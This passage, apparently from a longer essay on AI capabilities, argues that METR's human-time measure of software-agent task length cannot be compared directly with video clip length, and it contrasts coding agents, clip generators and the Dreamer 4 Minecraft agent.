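Sora's computing power went to coding products, a type of AI that has advanced very quickly on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that publicly available models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The leading clip generators produce about 30 seconds of video at a time. The first figure is the time a person needs to do a task and the second is the length of a video, so comparing them does not show that language-based agents are thousands of times better at long tasks.

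METR's figure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may finish much sooner. A video's length has no fixed relation to the difficulty of what it shows. A ten-second time-lapse can show builders putting up a house over a year, and a person might need several minutes to find a Sokoban solution that plays in ten seconds. To put a video model on METR's scale, researchers would have to time skilled people on a wide range of visual tasks and find the human completion time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

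A software agent can also run its code, read the error message and try again, and it can keep notes in files. A clip generator usually gets one attempt, with no feedback on whether its last move worked. Grading differs too, because a program that passes its tests can count as a success even if the agent made many mistakes while writing it, whereas a strict video test fails a solution for one illegal move. In ViDecide's Sokoban tests, this stricter rule alone nearly halved the score of the model that generated all frames together.

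Dreamer 4 allows a slightly closer comparison with the models METR tests, because it acts and observes the results. Minecraft advances 20 steps a second, so getting a diamond in 20,000 actions takes about 17 minutes. Dreamer 4 rarely got one, so its success rate was far below the 50% that METR uses as its threshold. But it had learned only one game, while the models METR tests have learned from a huge body of text, and their tasks mostly consist of writing text.

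The contrast is still informative about breadth, because long software tasks require an agent to break a problem into parts, notice errors and change its approach. These abilities matter under all three definitions, and video models have barely shown them without help. METR's tasks are largely about software, however, so they provide little evidence about folding a shirt or catching a falling glass. If video models prove to be a useful component, they are likely to help with precise movement, which is GPT-6 Astra's weak point in simulated robot tasks. But video models' predictions are also least reliable where hands and objects touch.
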